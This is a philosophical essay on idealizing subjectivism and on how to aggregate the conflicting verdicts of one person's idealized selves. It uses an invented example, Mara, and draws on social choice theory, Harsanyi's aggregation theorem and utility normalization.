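# Combining the verdicts of one person's idealized selves when they disagree

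## Idealized selves and the problem of their disagreement

Many philosophers tie what is good for a person, or what she has reason to do, to what she cares about. Few tie it to her current desires, since people can want things by mistake. They usually ask instead what she would want if she were better placed to judge, for example if she knew all the relevant facts, had reflected for a very long time, or had resolved the contradictions among her desires. An *idealized self* is a hypothetical version of a person, improved in some such way. An *idealization procedure* is the process that would turn the actual person into that version, whether or not anyone could carry it out.

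A person may have more than one idealized self. Several idealization procedures may look equally good, or a single procedure may produce different selves depending on the order in which she encounters facts and arguments, and these selves may want different lives for her. A theory that bases its account of her good on the idealized verdict then needs either a way to reach a single verdict from many or an argument that it does not need one. Although the problem concerns a single person, it resembles a committee's, and many of the tools for it come from social choice theory, which studies how the preferences of many people can yield one collective ranking.

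### From mistaken desires to idealized ones

The standard example of a mistaken desire comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams considers whether the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. If the man drinks, his desire and his belief explain why he did it, just as they would if the belief were true. But it is very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol, and Williams concludes that he has none. On Williams's rule, a desire gives a person no reason for an act if the desire itself depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the act would help to satisfy it. Both conditions apply here. The man's desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on his mistake about its contents. His desire for gin does not depend on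 that mistake, but drinking petrol would not help to satisfy it.

A person may also have a reason he doesn't know about, because he is unaware of a fact that would move him if he learned it. Williams adds that the fact must bear fairly closely on his action. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a person who has no desire to taste pineapple but would love it if he tried it. He may benefit from tasting it even though he doesn't want to.

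In these cases idealization only supplies a missing fact, and the man's taste for gin doesn't change. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, suspects that idealization gets too much of its appeal from cases like this, since most of what theorists ask of it is harder. One of his examples is a woman who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and who pays each time she swaps tickets. Another has a sadistic desire to see her co-worker fail and wishes she didn't have it. Both women may have all their facts right, so idealizing them requires some way to settle which of their conflicting attitudes gives way. Carlsmith assumes that people start out with tangled attitudes and that idealization is supposed to produce a finished list of goals from them. If people already had such a list, idealization would have little to do except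 correct errors about means.

### What idealizing subjectivism claims

Carlsmith calls the general view *idealizing subjectivism*. He defines it as the view that X has intrinsic value relative to a person A if and only if, and because, A would hold certain evaluative attitudes toward X after some idealization procedure. He uses "evaluative attitudes" broadly to include desires, judgments, commitments and plans. "Relative to A" means roughly that X's value gives A, but not necessarily anyone else, reasons to act. The definition doesn't specify the procedure, which could consist of full information, vivid imagination, greater coherence, long reflection or some mixture.

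The words "and because" are essential to the view, since without them a believer in objective values could accept the definition too. Suppose that pleasure is good whatever anyone thinks about it, and that a fully informed person would know this. Idealized A would then value pleasure, and pleasure would be valuable, so the two would match in every case. But idealized A would only be recognizing a value that was already there. An idealizing subjectivist holds instead that pleasure is valuable because idealized A would value it. Sobel describes this as a contrast between tracking and grounding. On a subjective account, the right sort of desire grounds the truth about what is good for someone and does not merely track it.

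That commitment is open to an objection from the philosopher David Enoch, which Sobel sets out and answers. It makes sense to clean a watch and charge its battery, because there is a correct time that the watch may get wrong. If the watch's reading determined what time it was, every reading would be right and a flat battery would not be a defect. By the same reasoning, Enoch argues, improving someone's desires makes sense only if there is something for them to get right, and the subjectivist denies that there is.

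Sobel replies that the information is meant instead to give the person an accurate picture of what each option would be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have her clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order, without assuming that any flavour is best independently of her liking it. This seems right as a defence of information, but it does less to defend the other parts of idealization. The woman with the circular preferences could have an accurate picture of all three cities and would still have to drop one of her preferences.

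Versions of the view differ in what they try to explain. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) surveys the best-known ones as "ideal-advisor" accounts. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that calling an act morally right means that any ideal observer would approve of it, where an ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, has unlimited imagination, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Richard Brandt, in 1979, counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant information to mind. Michael Smith held in 1994 that a claim about what someone has reason to do is true only if the desires of fully rational agents would converge on it. *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) considers one individual at a time and defines what is good for a person A as what A+, a version of A with full information and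 unlimited powers of thought and imagination, would want A to seek in A's actual circumstances.

Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. The question for Lonnie-Plus concerns what to want in Lonnie's place, because his own wants may be quite different. (He has no use for further information, for one thing, since he already has all of it.)

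Strictly speaking, Railton's view does not fit the "and because" clause. He writes that the facts about Lonnie's body and situation make it true that Lonnie has an interest in clear liquids, and that this interest explains what Lonnie-Plus would want. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, reads him similarly, as holding that natural facts independent of anyone's opinion constitute non-moral value. Still, it seems doubtful that Railton could set aside a disagreement between two versions of Lonnie-Plus and consult the underlying facts instead. He identifies the relevant facts as those that A+ would draw on in forming a view, so if two versions of A+ formed different views from the same facts, it would be unclear which interest those facts support.

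### Nothing outside the verdicts to appeal to

Enoch's watch also shows why disagreement among idealized selves is worse than ordinary disagreement among experts. Suppose someone has three watches that show different times. If there is a correct time independent of the readings, she can ask which watch has been reliable in the past, or average the readings in the hope that the errors cancel. But if the readings constitute the time, it makes no sense to ask which watch is right, and there are no errors to cancel. She could still take the average, but she would need another reason for doing so.

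An idealizing subjectivist whose theory yields several idealized selves is in that second position. If one of a person's idealized selves wants her to spend her life on music and another wants her to teach, no further fact about value shows which self is wrong. Both verdicts came from acceptable idealizations, which is the only credential the theory recognizes.

Adler points out that the matter is trivial with a single advisor, because the facts about value reduce to what that advisor prefers. With several, the theorist must either show that they would all agree or explain what the facts are when they don't. He finds it curious that metaethicists have not discussed this problem at length. Adler is writing about moral goodness, and his advisors are many actual people under idealized conditions. A theory of one person's good is designed to have a single advisor, A+, but it avoids the problem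 only if the description of A+ picks out a single set of wants.

Railton takes up this difficulty in a footnote. He notes that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case several lives would tie for best, and he regards this pluralism as harmless. He is more worried about whether the description of A+ is definite enough to determine what A+ wants. He hopes that small changes in belief have fairly definite effects on desire, so that a long chain of them could lead from A to A+, provided that their order makes no difference in the end. He admits that this is a big "if". If it fails, the actual person would be left with contrary instructions from two selves who each firmly prefer a different life. This differs from the harmless tie, in which one self is indifferent between two lives and the actual person is free to choose either.

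Carlsmith doubts that such disagreement would make idealization useless. He thinks it unlikely that many of his possible selves would want to devote the universe to helium or to eat as many bricks as they could. If no remotely plausible idealized self wants him to eat bricks, a life of eating bricks would be a mistake for him, however much the selves disagree about other things.

He then mentions some ways of handling the disagreement: averaging between the selves, picking one at random, having them vote or negotiate, and putting them behind a veil of ignorance, where each must choose without knowing which self it will be. He writes that all of these "raise questions about circularity/continuing indeterminacy", but he denies that this makes them equally good. People who are unsure which voting procedure to use can still agree to reject "the one that causes everyone to lose horribly".

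Carlsmith does not elaborate on that sentence. The indeterminacy continues because each item on his list names a family of procedures. "Let them vote" does not specify a voting rule, and different rules can select different lives from the same votes. The circularity appears when someone asks the selves to choose the rule, since they may disagree about that too, and their answers would also need combining. His closing remark about rejection is more hopeful, because it suggests that a person might know that some rules are bad before she knows which rule is best, or even if no rule is best. Whether that is true, and how much it would rule out, depends on how the procedures behave when applied to actual disagreements.

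### Mara and her hundred selves

Mara, an example invented for this report, has to choose one of four lives: activism (A), music (B), teaching (C) or swindling (D). She has 100 idealized selves in three groups, and the selves within a group agree exactly. Each self gives every life a utility, a number expressing how strongly that self favours the life for the actual Mara. Each self uses its own scale, from 0 for the worst of the four lives to 100 for the best.

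| Group | Number of selves | Activism (A) | Music (B) | Teaching (C) | Swindling (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 100 | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| Second | 35 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Third | 25 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 0 |

The group sizes are stipulated, which leaves open what would justify counting hypothetical selves or giving each of them equal weight.

A *profile* is the full list of the rankings or utilities that the selves give to the options. Mara's has 100 entries, which the table compresses into three rows. The *ordinal* information in her profile is only the order in which each self ranks the options. From best to worst, the first group ranks them A, C, B, D; the second B, C, A, D; and the third C, B, A, D. *Cardinal* information adds how much higher a self ranks one option than another, on that self's own scale. For a self in the first group, activism is 30 points above teaching and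 teaching is 50 points above music, so teaching is closer to activism than to music. On the usual interpretation, these numbers describe attitudes to gambles, so a first-group self that gives teaching 70 is indifferent between teaching for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of activism and a 30 per cent chance of swindling.

The table doesn't show how the scales of different selves compare. The first group's 100 for activism and the second group's 100 for music both mean "best of the four", but a first-group self might care more or less about activism than a second-group self cares about music. To add or average the numbers, Mara would first need a *normalization*, a convention for making the scales comparable.

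An *aggregation rule* takes a profile and returns a choice, a ranking or a lottery over the options. The rule "Choose the life that the most selves rank first" needs only ordinal information, while "Add up the utilities and choose the life with the highest total" needs cardinal information and a normalization. Adler defines his aggregation function over every profile the advisors might have. The same standard is sensible here, because a rule that must also cover selves with other preferences can't be written just to fit a result someone already likes.

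One option *dominates* another if every self prefers it. Teaching, activism and music each dominate swindling, since all 100 selves rank them higher. Dominance is purely ordinal, so no question about scales arises. Adler requires his aggregation function to satisfy a very similar condition, the weak Pareto principle, under which the collective ranking must put x above y if every advisor strictly prefers x to y.

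A life is dominated only if there is a single alternative that every self prefers to it. It is not enough that each self prefers some alternative, if the alternatives differ. Suppose that the third group did not exist. The remaining 75 selves would all prefer another life to teaching, with the first group choosing activism and the second choosing music. Teaching would still not be dominated, because the first group prefers it to music and the second prefers it to activism. In the full table, activism, music and teaching are each some group's favourite, and swindling is the only dominated life.

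The example stipulates that all of Mara's idealized selves rank swindling last, but idealizing subjectivism does not guarantee this. Railton grants that some people may be constituted so that their good includes things others find repulsive. If even one of Mara's selves had ranked swindling first, no other life would have dominated it.

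## Why idealized selves diverge, and which of them count

Railton hoped for a definite idealized self, but there would be none if reflection were *path-dependent*, meaning that its end point depended on the order in which a person encountered facts, arguments and experiences.

The order in which people learn facts and have experiences could matter because their desires can change along the way. Michael Smith thinks deliberation creates and destroys desires mainly because people look for a systematic justification of the ones they have. Suppose Mara does this after a year among campaigners. She settles on the principle that she should fight the worst injustices within her reach, and her interest in music, which doesn't fit the principle, shrinks to a hobby. When she later hears a great pianist, she enjoys the concert and goes back to work. If she had heard the pianist first, she might have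 settled on the principle that she should do one difficult thing superbly, and later thought of the campaigners as people she should give money to. Both versions of Mara end up with the same facts and experiences, and both may have reasoned without error.

### Order effects among professional philosophers

Some experimental evidence suggests that the order in which people consider moral cases can affect their judgments, even if they are professional philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases in different orders. In the best-known pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a man into its path, which kills him. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from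 extremely morally good to extremely morally bad.

People who see Push first tend to condemn both cases, while those who see Switch first tend to accept Switch but still condemn Push. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* that 73 per cent of the philosophers gave both cases the same rating when Push came first, against 54 per cent when Switch came first. Among those with PhDs and a background in ethics, the figures were 75 and 50 per cent. The comparison groups showed order effects of about the same size.

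After the cases, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect of it. Anyone who rates Push as worse than Switch could cite the doctrine in support. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012), 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, and 46 per cent if they had seen Push first. When the order of another pair of cases, about moral luck, favoured the same answer, the gap grew to 70 against 28 per cent. These results are closer to Mara's story than the ratings are, because every philosopher had seen all the cases by then, yet the groups still favoured different principles.

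A larger study replicated the effect on ratings but not the effect on principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told a random half of the participants to consider arguments against their first reaction and to imagine variants of each case, and blocked any answer for 15 seconds. Across all participants, 45 per cent rated Push and Switch alike when Switch came second, compared with 24 per cent when it came first. Philosophers were about as susceptible as everyone else. The instruction to reflect doubled the median time on the first case, from 49 to 98 seconds, but did not detectably shrink the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the cases, claimed expertise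 on them, or said their opinions had been stable before the experiment.

But 59 per cent of the philosophers endorsed double effect when Switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the earlier study's. The confidence interval excludes that study's 16-point gap. This doesn't quite refute the earlier result, because the questionnaires differed and only 66 philosophers without prior knowledge of such research answered under conditions close to the original. The order effect on ratings looks much more secure. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* cites several other studies in which people judged Switch less permissible after a case like Push.

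It is unclear how much of this carries over to idealized selves. The participants spent a minute or two on each case, while an idealized self has as long as she likes and could notice that the order was swaying her. The studies also don't show that the effects last, and path dependence requires a difference that survives to the end of reflection. On the other hand, training, familiarity and a pause for thought each provide a little of what idealization is supposed to provide, and none of them detectably helped. An idealized self must also receive her information in some form, and the form might affect her verdict. In the same study, 79 per cent of philosophers chose a risky rescue plan when the plans were described in terms of how many people would die, but only 32 per cent did when the same plans were described in terms of how many would be saved.

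A defender of idealization might propose to cancel such effects, as the tester in Sobel's ice-cream example does by varying the order of the flavours. That works if the person has a stable liking that the taste of toothpaste temporarily distorts. If the liking itself depends on the order, varying the order produces several different results. The tester could average them, but that means combining verdicts that disagree, which is the problem idealization was supposed to avoid.

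### Conflicts that information leaves open

Idealized selves could diverge even if order made no difference. The woman with circular preferences among three cities, for example, could reach a consistent ranking by dropping any one of her three preferences. If she drops her preference for Los Angeles over New York, New York ranks first. If she drops New York over San Francisco, San Francisco does, and if she drops San Francisco over Los Angeles, Los Angeles does. Carlsmith stipulates that she would end up with New York first, but her circular preferences don't require that.

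Conflicts among basic values may work the same way. Mara cares about justice, music and the children she could teach. If she had complete knowledge of the lives open to her, she would know how much of each value she would have to give up for the others. She still might not know how much she should be willing to give up, and she may not have had a settled view about that to begin with.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) gave an early description of this kind of divergence within one person. It proposes that a powerful AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, so far as those wishes cohere. To do this, the AI would first have to extrapolate what each individual would want. Yudkowsky uses *muddle* for self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain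 if he didn't. He uses *spread* for an extrapolation that is random, intractable or otherwise unpredictable, such as one that gives someone a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.

Muddle in an actual person can become spread among her idealized selves, since a contradiction may have several resolutions, as with the three cities. Yudkowsky also notes that a person's wish to be better can increase spread, because uncertainty about what kind of person to become affects many later decisions. That wish can also reduce spread, since someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

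Spread can also occur when a person has only one idealized self. In Yudkowsky's definition, the 30 per cent may reflect quantum randomness, an unknown fact, or a calculation too hard to carry out. If the idealization procedure is fully specified, only the randomness gives the person more than one idealized self. In the other two cases, the procedure has a single result that observers can't predict. The difference matters little for Yudkowsky's purpose, because an AI that can't predict what people would want has reason for caution whatever the cause. Yudkowsky would have it leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable, and stop or call a programmer if the extrapolation becomes too chaotic. An idealizing subjectivist can't resolve real disagreement by waiting for a better prediction, because there is no single result to predict.

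### Too many lives for one point of view

Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) cast doubt on whether any single person, however well informed, could settle these conflicts by comparing all the possible lives directly. To know what a life is like from the inside, a judge would seem to need the tastes and the ignorance of the person who lives it. Someone who grew up in a closed religious community may never have heard of most other ways to live, and this is part of what her life is like for her. A judge who knows all the alternatives can't see that life in quite the same way. Her own character also makes some lives easier for her to appreciate than others. If she tries to avoid this by taking up each life's outlook in turn, she may rank the lives differently each time.

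Horne (2022) develops the difficulty in *Too many cooks* with a character called Greenie. Like many people, Greenie wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation and good relationships, and she very strongly wants to protect the environment. She could satisfy these desires about equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology. Horne adds that Greenie might flourish as an eco-terrorist, with close friends among the other terrorists, interesting attacks to plan and an overwhelming sense of purpose. Someone who believes in objective values can rule this life out because it involves killing people, but a subjectivist can do so only if Greenie's idealized selves would reject it.

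Horne then poses a dilemma. If one idealized Greenie can keep all these lives in mind at once and finds them equally attractive, the actual Greenie has equally strong reasons to become a banker, a biologist or a terrorist, and no way to choose. If nobody can keep them all in mind at once, Greenie has many idealized selves, each with her own conception of a good life, and some of them can't stand each other. The terrorist despises the conservationist's comfortable, modest contribution, and the conservationist is horrified by the terrorist's violence.

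The dilemma leaves out the best case for the subjectivist, in which one idealized Greenie can compare the lives and clearly prefers one. Horne has to assume that this case is unusual. Horne's reason is that many different lives would satisfy a person's general desires in different proportions but to about the same degree overall. That seems plausible for the marine biologist and the climate scientist. It is less obvious for the terrorist, because a fully informed Greenie would also vividly understand what a bombing does to its victims, and that might put her off. Still, the subjectivist can't guarantee that it would put off every idealized version of her.

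Disagreement between idealized selves causes more trouble than a single self's indifference between several lives. Railton regarded such indifference as harmless. Horne finds even this troubling, since flipping a coin seems a frivolous way to choose a life, but at least no self objects to the outcome. When selves do disagree, there may be a great many of them, because it isn't clear that idealization has to preserve all of a person's desires. The banker might ruin her health and gain so much in everything else she cares about that the trade seems reasonable. To exclude her, the subjectivist would have to explain why Greenie's desire for health must survive idealization.

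### The case for convergence

Smith would deny that one person's idealized selves diverge. On his view, a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a maximally coherent set of desires that she can justify. He holds that a justification must be one that other people could also see as a justification, so fully rational people would share the same desires. They might lead different lives, but they would agree about what to do in any given circumstances. If that is right, all fully rational people would agree about what Mara should do in her circumstances, and so would her own idealized selves.

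*Ordering Convergence* is Adler's name for the assumption that all idealized advisors must rank the options identically, and he explains how Smith's argument might establish it. Suppose two advisors have the same information, reason equally well and know each other's preferences. If they disagree, each has to admit that she can't justify her preferences to the other, who has overlooked nothing and still prefers something else. So neither meets Smith's standard.

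Adler replies that this works only if a justification can't refer to the person who gives it. One advisor might prefer Renaissance painting because it fits the aesthetic values she has had since childhood, and another might prefer modern painting for the same kind of reason. They can understand each other fully and still disagree. Smith could insist that rational justifications must leave out such personal facts, but Adler thinks the concept of rationality doesn't clearly require this. In a long tradition from Hume to modern decision theory, preferences are rational as long as they are coherent, even if they include a preference for eating mud. Adler concedes that rationality might turn out to include Smith's requirement, just as water turned out to be H2O, and he thinks a theorist could reasonably believe or deny that it does.

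Unlike the two art lovers, Mara's selves all had the same childhood, so they can all appeal to the values she grew up with. This may not help Smith, because one childhood can supply conflicting values. One self might appeal to Mara's piano lessons and another to her parents' political meetings, and both could remember everything and still disagree about which matters more.

Smith also suggests that if rational people would not converge, there are no moral facts. Applied to Mara, this would mean that nothing is better or worse for her if her selves disagree, which seems too strong. Adler points out that some aggregation rules yield moral facts even when advisors disagree about a good deal, and all of Mara's selves prefer teaching to swindling. How far idealized people disagree probably depends on the question. Adler finds it hard to believe that any advisor would prefer an outcome in which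 more babies are tortured, other things equal. He finds disagreement much easier to believe in when the choice is between physical injury, loss of liberty and pain. Mara's choice between activism, music and teaching looks more like this second case.

### Two proposed tie-breakers

Perhaps several selves survive idealization but one of them has more authority than the rest. Horne considers whether the virtues people look for in theories, such as simplicity and elegance, could identify that self. If simplicity gives a self more authority regardless of what the person cares about, it is an objective value of the kind that subjectivists reject. A subjectivist might answer that simplicity is part of what it means to idealize someone. But Horne argues that every idealized self would then already meet the standard, so simplicity couldn't break a tie between them.

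This argument is a little too quick, because simplicity comes in degrees. A theorist could call a self ideal only if no other version of the person has simpler values. Horne replies that the theorist would then need an argument that one self usually has simpler values than the rest, and it is hard to see what that argument would be. The simplest set of values may also not be the most elegant, so the theorist would have to decide how much weight to give simplicity and elegance.

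The other proposal is that a person should follow whichever idealized self is closest to who she is now. This has more appeal, since that self would seem less alien and her advice would be easier to understand. But the answer can depend on how closeness is measured. Suppose Mara has loved music since she was six and for the past year has cared even more intensely about injustice. Measuring by how long she has held a value favours music, while measuring by how strongly she holds it favours activism. Horne mentions both measures, along with the number of values preserved and the number of things that follow from them. Even with an agreed measure, several selves might be equally close.

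Horne also argues that closeness is the wrong thing to care about. People idealize because their present desires may rest on ignorance and confusion, so it would be odd to give a self more authority for keeping more of those desires. And all the idealized selves are improved versions of the same person, so none is more truly her than the others.

The latter point seems less convincing. A subjectivist starts from Mara's actual attitudes because she wants to explain Mara's good, and she might think this gives her a reason to care how much of Mara is left after idealization. Horne also gives the actual person some authority, since Horne's solution lets that person choose which idealized self to follow. Still, the starting point can matter even if staying close to it is no better. If Mara's most distant idealized self is distant because it corrected more of her mistakes, the distance counts in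 that self's favour.

### Counting the selves

If the idealized selves don't converge and there is no tie-breaker, a theorist has to take all of them into account, and many ways of doing so depend on how many selves there are of each kind. She therefore has to decide first which selves to include. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might consider it brainwashing before reading it and enlightening afterwards. If an acceptable idealization can include reading the novel, some of the altruist's idealized selves are egoists.

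Even if we agree on a list of procedures, there are several ways to count the selves they produce. If selves who reach the same end point count as one, Mara has three selves rather than 100, since the members of each group agree exactly about the four lives. Activism, music and teaching then have one supporter each. But the selves who favor music might disagree about something else, such as whether she should play jazz or Bach. If that difference matters, they count as two selves, and music has two supporters.

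Counting paths raises the same difficulty. Suppose the table lists one self for each path of reflection, and 35 of the 100 paths lead to music. On each of these 35 paths, Mara spends a month reading and a month travelling, and she reaches the same view whichever comes first. A theorist who treats the two orders as different paths will count 70 selves in the second group instead of 35. Music then has the support of 70 selves out of 135, a majority, although no self's view has changed. If the theorist splits the third group's paths instead, teaching becomes the most popular first choice.

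| Paths counted twice as finely | Selves for activism | Selves for music | Selves for teaching | Total | Most popular first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 | Activism (40%) |
| Second group's | 40 | 70 | 25 | 135 | Music (52%) |
| Third group's | 40 | 35 | 50 | 125 | Teaching (40%) |

Dividing all the paths equally finely would solve the problem if they consisted of the same events in different orders. But one path might include studying at a conservatory and another living in a refugee camp, and then it is unclear what would count as dividing them equally finely.

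We could instead count starting points, drawing on Horne's remark that a person has as many idealized selves as there are consistent sets of desires and values in her actual outlook, including sets with only one member. If Mara has three compatible desires, to make music, to fight injustice and to teach, they form seven non-empty sets, four of which include music. If we describe her desire to make music as two desires, one to play and one to compose, there are 15 sets, and 12 include at least one musical desire. Music's share rises from 57 to 80 per cent because we described her differently. Horne doesn't propose using the sets this way, but the example shows that counting them isn't neutral.

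Weighting the paths by probability looks more promising. If there is a 35 per cent chance that idealization would lead Mara to music, dividing the paths more finely only splits that 35 per cent among more of them. But it is hard to say where the probabilities come from. Nobody is going to put Mara through the procedure, so there is no record of how often it ends in music. A theorist could use Mara's chances of meeting certain books and people in her actual surroundings, but then what is good for Mara might depend on which books her local shop stocks. The theorist could instead treat all paths as equally likely, but then the probabilities again depend on how the paths are divided.

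A further question is whether each self should have equal weight. Adler adopts an axiom called Anonymity, which rules out favouring one advisor over another by requiring the collective ranking to stay the same if advisors swap preferences. He argues that no advisor can claim special expertise about the moral facts, because the advisors' preferences constitute those facts. The same reasoning seems to apply to Mara's selves. But Adler's advisors are actual people, so he can take their number as given. Anonymity doesn't determine whether two of Mara's paths lead to one self or two.

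Yudkowsky's one departure from equal weight is that he would give an extrapolated wish less influence the harder it would be to explain to the person as she is now. He calls this difficulty *distance*, and he would discount distant wishes more when they recommend something than when they warn against it. This resembles Horne's second tie-breaker, but the reason for it is partly practical, because a long extrapolation may go wrong without anyone noticing. That risk is a good reason to distrust a prediction about a distant self, but it would not show that her wishes matter less if the prediction were known to be correct.

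Any procedure that uses the number of selves depends on these choices. For example, if Mara picks a self at random, with an equal chance for each, her chance of a life in music is 35 per cent on the original count and 52 per cent if she splits each of the second group's paths in two. Her chance of picking a self who favours swindling is zero on either count.

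## Averaging the selves' values

Averaging uses every self's opinion and how strongly each self holds it. To find the *weighted average* for a life, a theorist multiplies each self's utility for that life by the self's weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. If Mara's 100 selves have equal weight, the average for activism is

0.40 × 100 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 48.5.

The same calculation gives music 53, teaching 74 and swindling 0, so teaching wins easily. This seems reasonable. Only 25 selves rank teaching first, but the others give it 60 or 70, while activism and music each get 40 or less from every self outside the group that favours it.

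However, this result depends on the convention that each self's scale runs from 0 to 100, which nothing requires. Suppose we multiply the first group's numbers by 5, so that activism gets 500, teaching 350, music 100 and swindling 0. The new numbers describe the same ranking and the same attitudes to gambles, since teaching's 350 is still 70 per cent of activism's 500, but activism now has the highest average. If we stretch the second group's scale instead, music has the highest average.

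| Scales | Activism | Music | Teaching | Swindling | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from 0 to 100 | 48.5 | 53 | 74 | 0 | Teaching |
| First group's numbers × 5 | 208.5 | 85 | 186 | 0 | Activism |
| Second group's numbers × 5 | 62.5 | 193 | 158 | 0 | Music |

A smaller stretch would be enough. Activism overtakes teaching once we multiply the first group's numbers by more than 3.125, and music overtakes it once we multiply the second group's by more than 2.5. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2017) compares averaging without a common scale to working out the Earth's mean temperature from Celsius readings in one hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings in the other. Mara's case is a little easier because she needs only a common unit, not a common zero. Adding 50 to all of one self's utilities raises the average of every life by the same amount, so the winner stays the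 same.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

A theorist might still wonder why she should average the utilities rather than multiply them or look only at the lowest. The best-known argument for a weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He opens *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by granting that critics had discredited the old idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities. His aggregation theorem restores the sum without first assuming that anyone can compare utilities.

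Mongin (1994) states the theorem for a group of individuals and a social observer. Applied to Mara, it has three premises:

- Each self's preferences among gambles satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which guarantee that she ranks gambles by their expected utility.
- The combined ranking of gambles satisfies the same axioms.
- If every self is indifferent between two gambles, the combined ranking is indifferent between them too. This is the *Pareto indifference* condition.

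It follows that the combined utility *u* is a weighted sum of the selves' utilities plus a constant:

*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*.

Roughly, if every self values two gambles equally, Pareto indifference requires that they also have the same combined value, so *u* depends only on the selves' utilities. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so the value of a fifty-fifty gamble between two lives is halfway between their values. Since this holds for each self and for *u*, the function from the selves' utilities to *u* must also be linear.

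The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Pareto indifference even permits negative ones, which would count a self's preference for a life against that life. If we add the weak Pareto principle, no weight needs to be negative, but one self could still have all the weight. As Mononen explains in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the weights have no meaning apart from the utilities they multiply. If we multiply the first group's utilities by 5 and divide its weight by 5, every sum stays the same. All three rows of the table therefore satisfy Harsanyi's premises, although each leads to a different recommendation.

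Mononen shows that this problem disappears if the combined ranking departs from expected utility in certain ways. One such ranking mixes the average with the utility of the worst-off individual. It responds differently when a different individual becomes the worst off, which reveals how the individuals' scales compare. But the method recovers scales and weights from an existing combined ranking, and Mara is still trying to construct one.

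The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose one self gives activism 1 and music 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and the combined ranking is indifferent between the two lives. The axioms then require it to be indifferent between either life and a coin toss between them. Diamond argued that the toss is fairer because it gives each party a chance. The objection seems more troubling for a society than for Mara. People can lose out if an institution always ignores them, whereas none of Mara's idealized selves will live the life she chooses. The combined ranking is also supposed to represent what is good for one person, who will have to make choices under uncertainty, so it's more natural to require it to be coherent than to require this of a committee's ranking.

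The numbers may not measure what the theorist wants to add. A first-group self may give teaching 70 because she cares about it nearly as much as activism, or because she dislikes risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report that Amartya Sen thought Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics, and they try to restore the connection. They start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and assume that it can extend to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then yields a weighted variant of the utilitarian sum. This may reassure someone who already has a utilitarian ranking, but Mara doesn't have one, since it would already compare her selves' gains and losses.

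### Putting the selves on one scale

Mara's original table uses *range normalization*, which makes the distance between the best and worst options the same for every self. Its results can depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose Mara could also become a mercenary. The first and third groups find this appalling and put it at −200 on their old scales, while the second group thinks it is exactly as bad as swindling. Fitting the first and third groups' scales back between 0 and 100 shrinks all their differences to a third of their former size. Music now averages 84.3 and teaching 82, so adding a life that every self ranks last or tied for last has changed which life comes first.

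Pettigrew makes a similar objection with a character called Hieronymous, who keeps imagining worse horrors. Each new horror becomes the bottom of his scale and raises his utility for everything else, including lemon ice cream. It seems wrong that he could make his life go better just by thinking of something worse.

*Variance normalization* equalizes how widely each self's utilities are spread around their mean. On Mara's four original lives, the standard deviations are 39.6, 40.2 and 37.4, so similar that this method barely changes anything and teaching still wins. It doesn't solve the mercenary problem, though, because when we apply it to all five lives, music comes out slightly ahead of teaching, as it did under range normalization.

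MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the fullest defence of variance normalization. They write mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to average the theories' verdicts, but the arithmetic is the same. They would avoid the mercenary problem by normalizing once over all the sets of options the person might ever face. If she normalizes separately for each choice, she may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in successive choices. Normalizing over all the sets requires a probability for each one, and they propose to use the probabilities she would assign before learning anything about the world. They admit that this is hard to apply, but they want a standard for correct choices rather than a practical method. An idealizing subjectivist can say the same, since nobody expects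 Mara to consult 100 idealized selves in practice.

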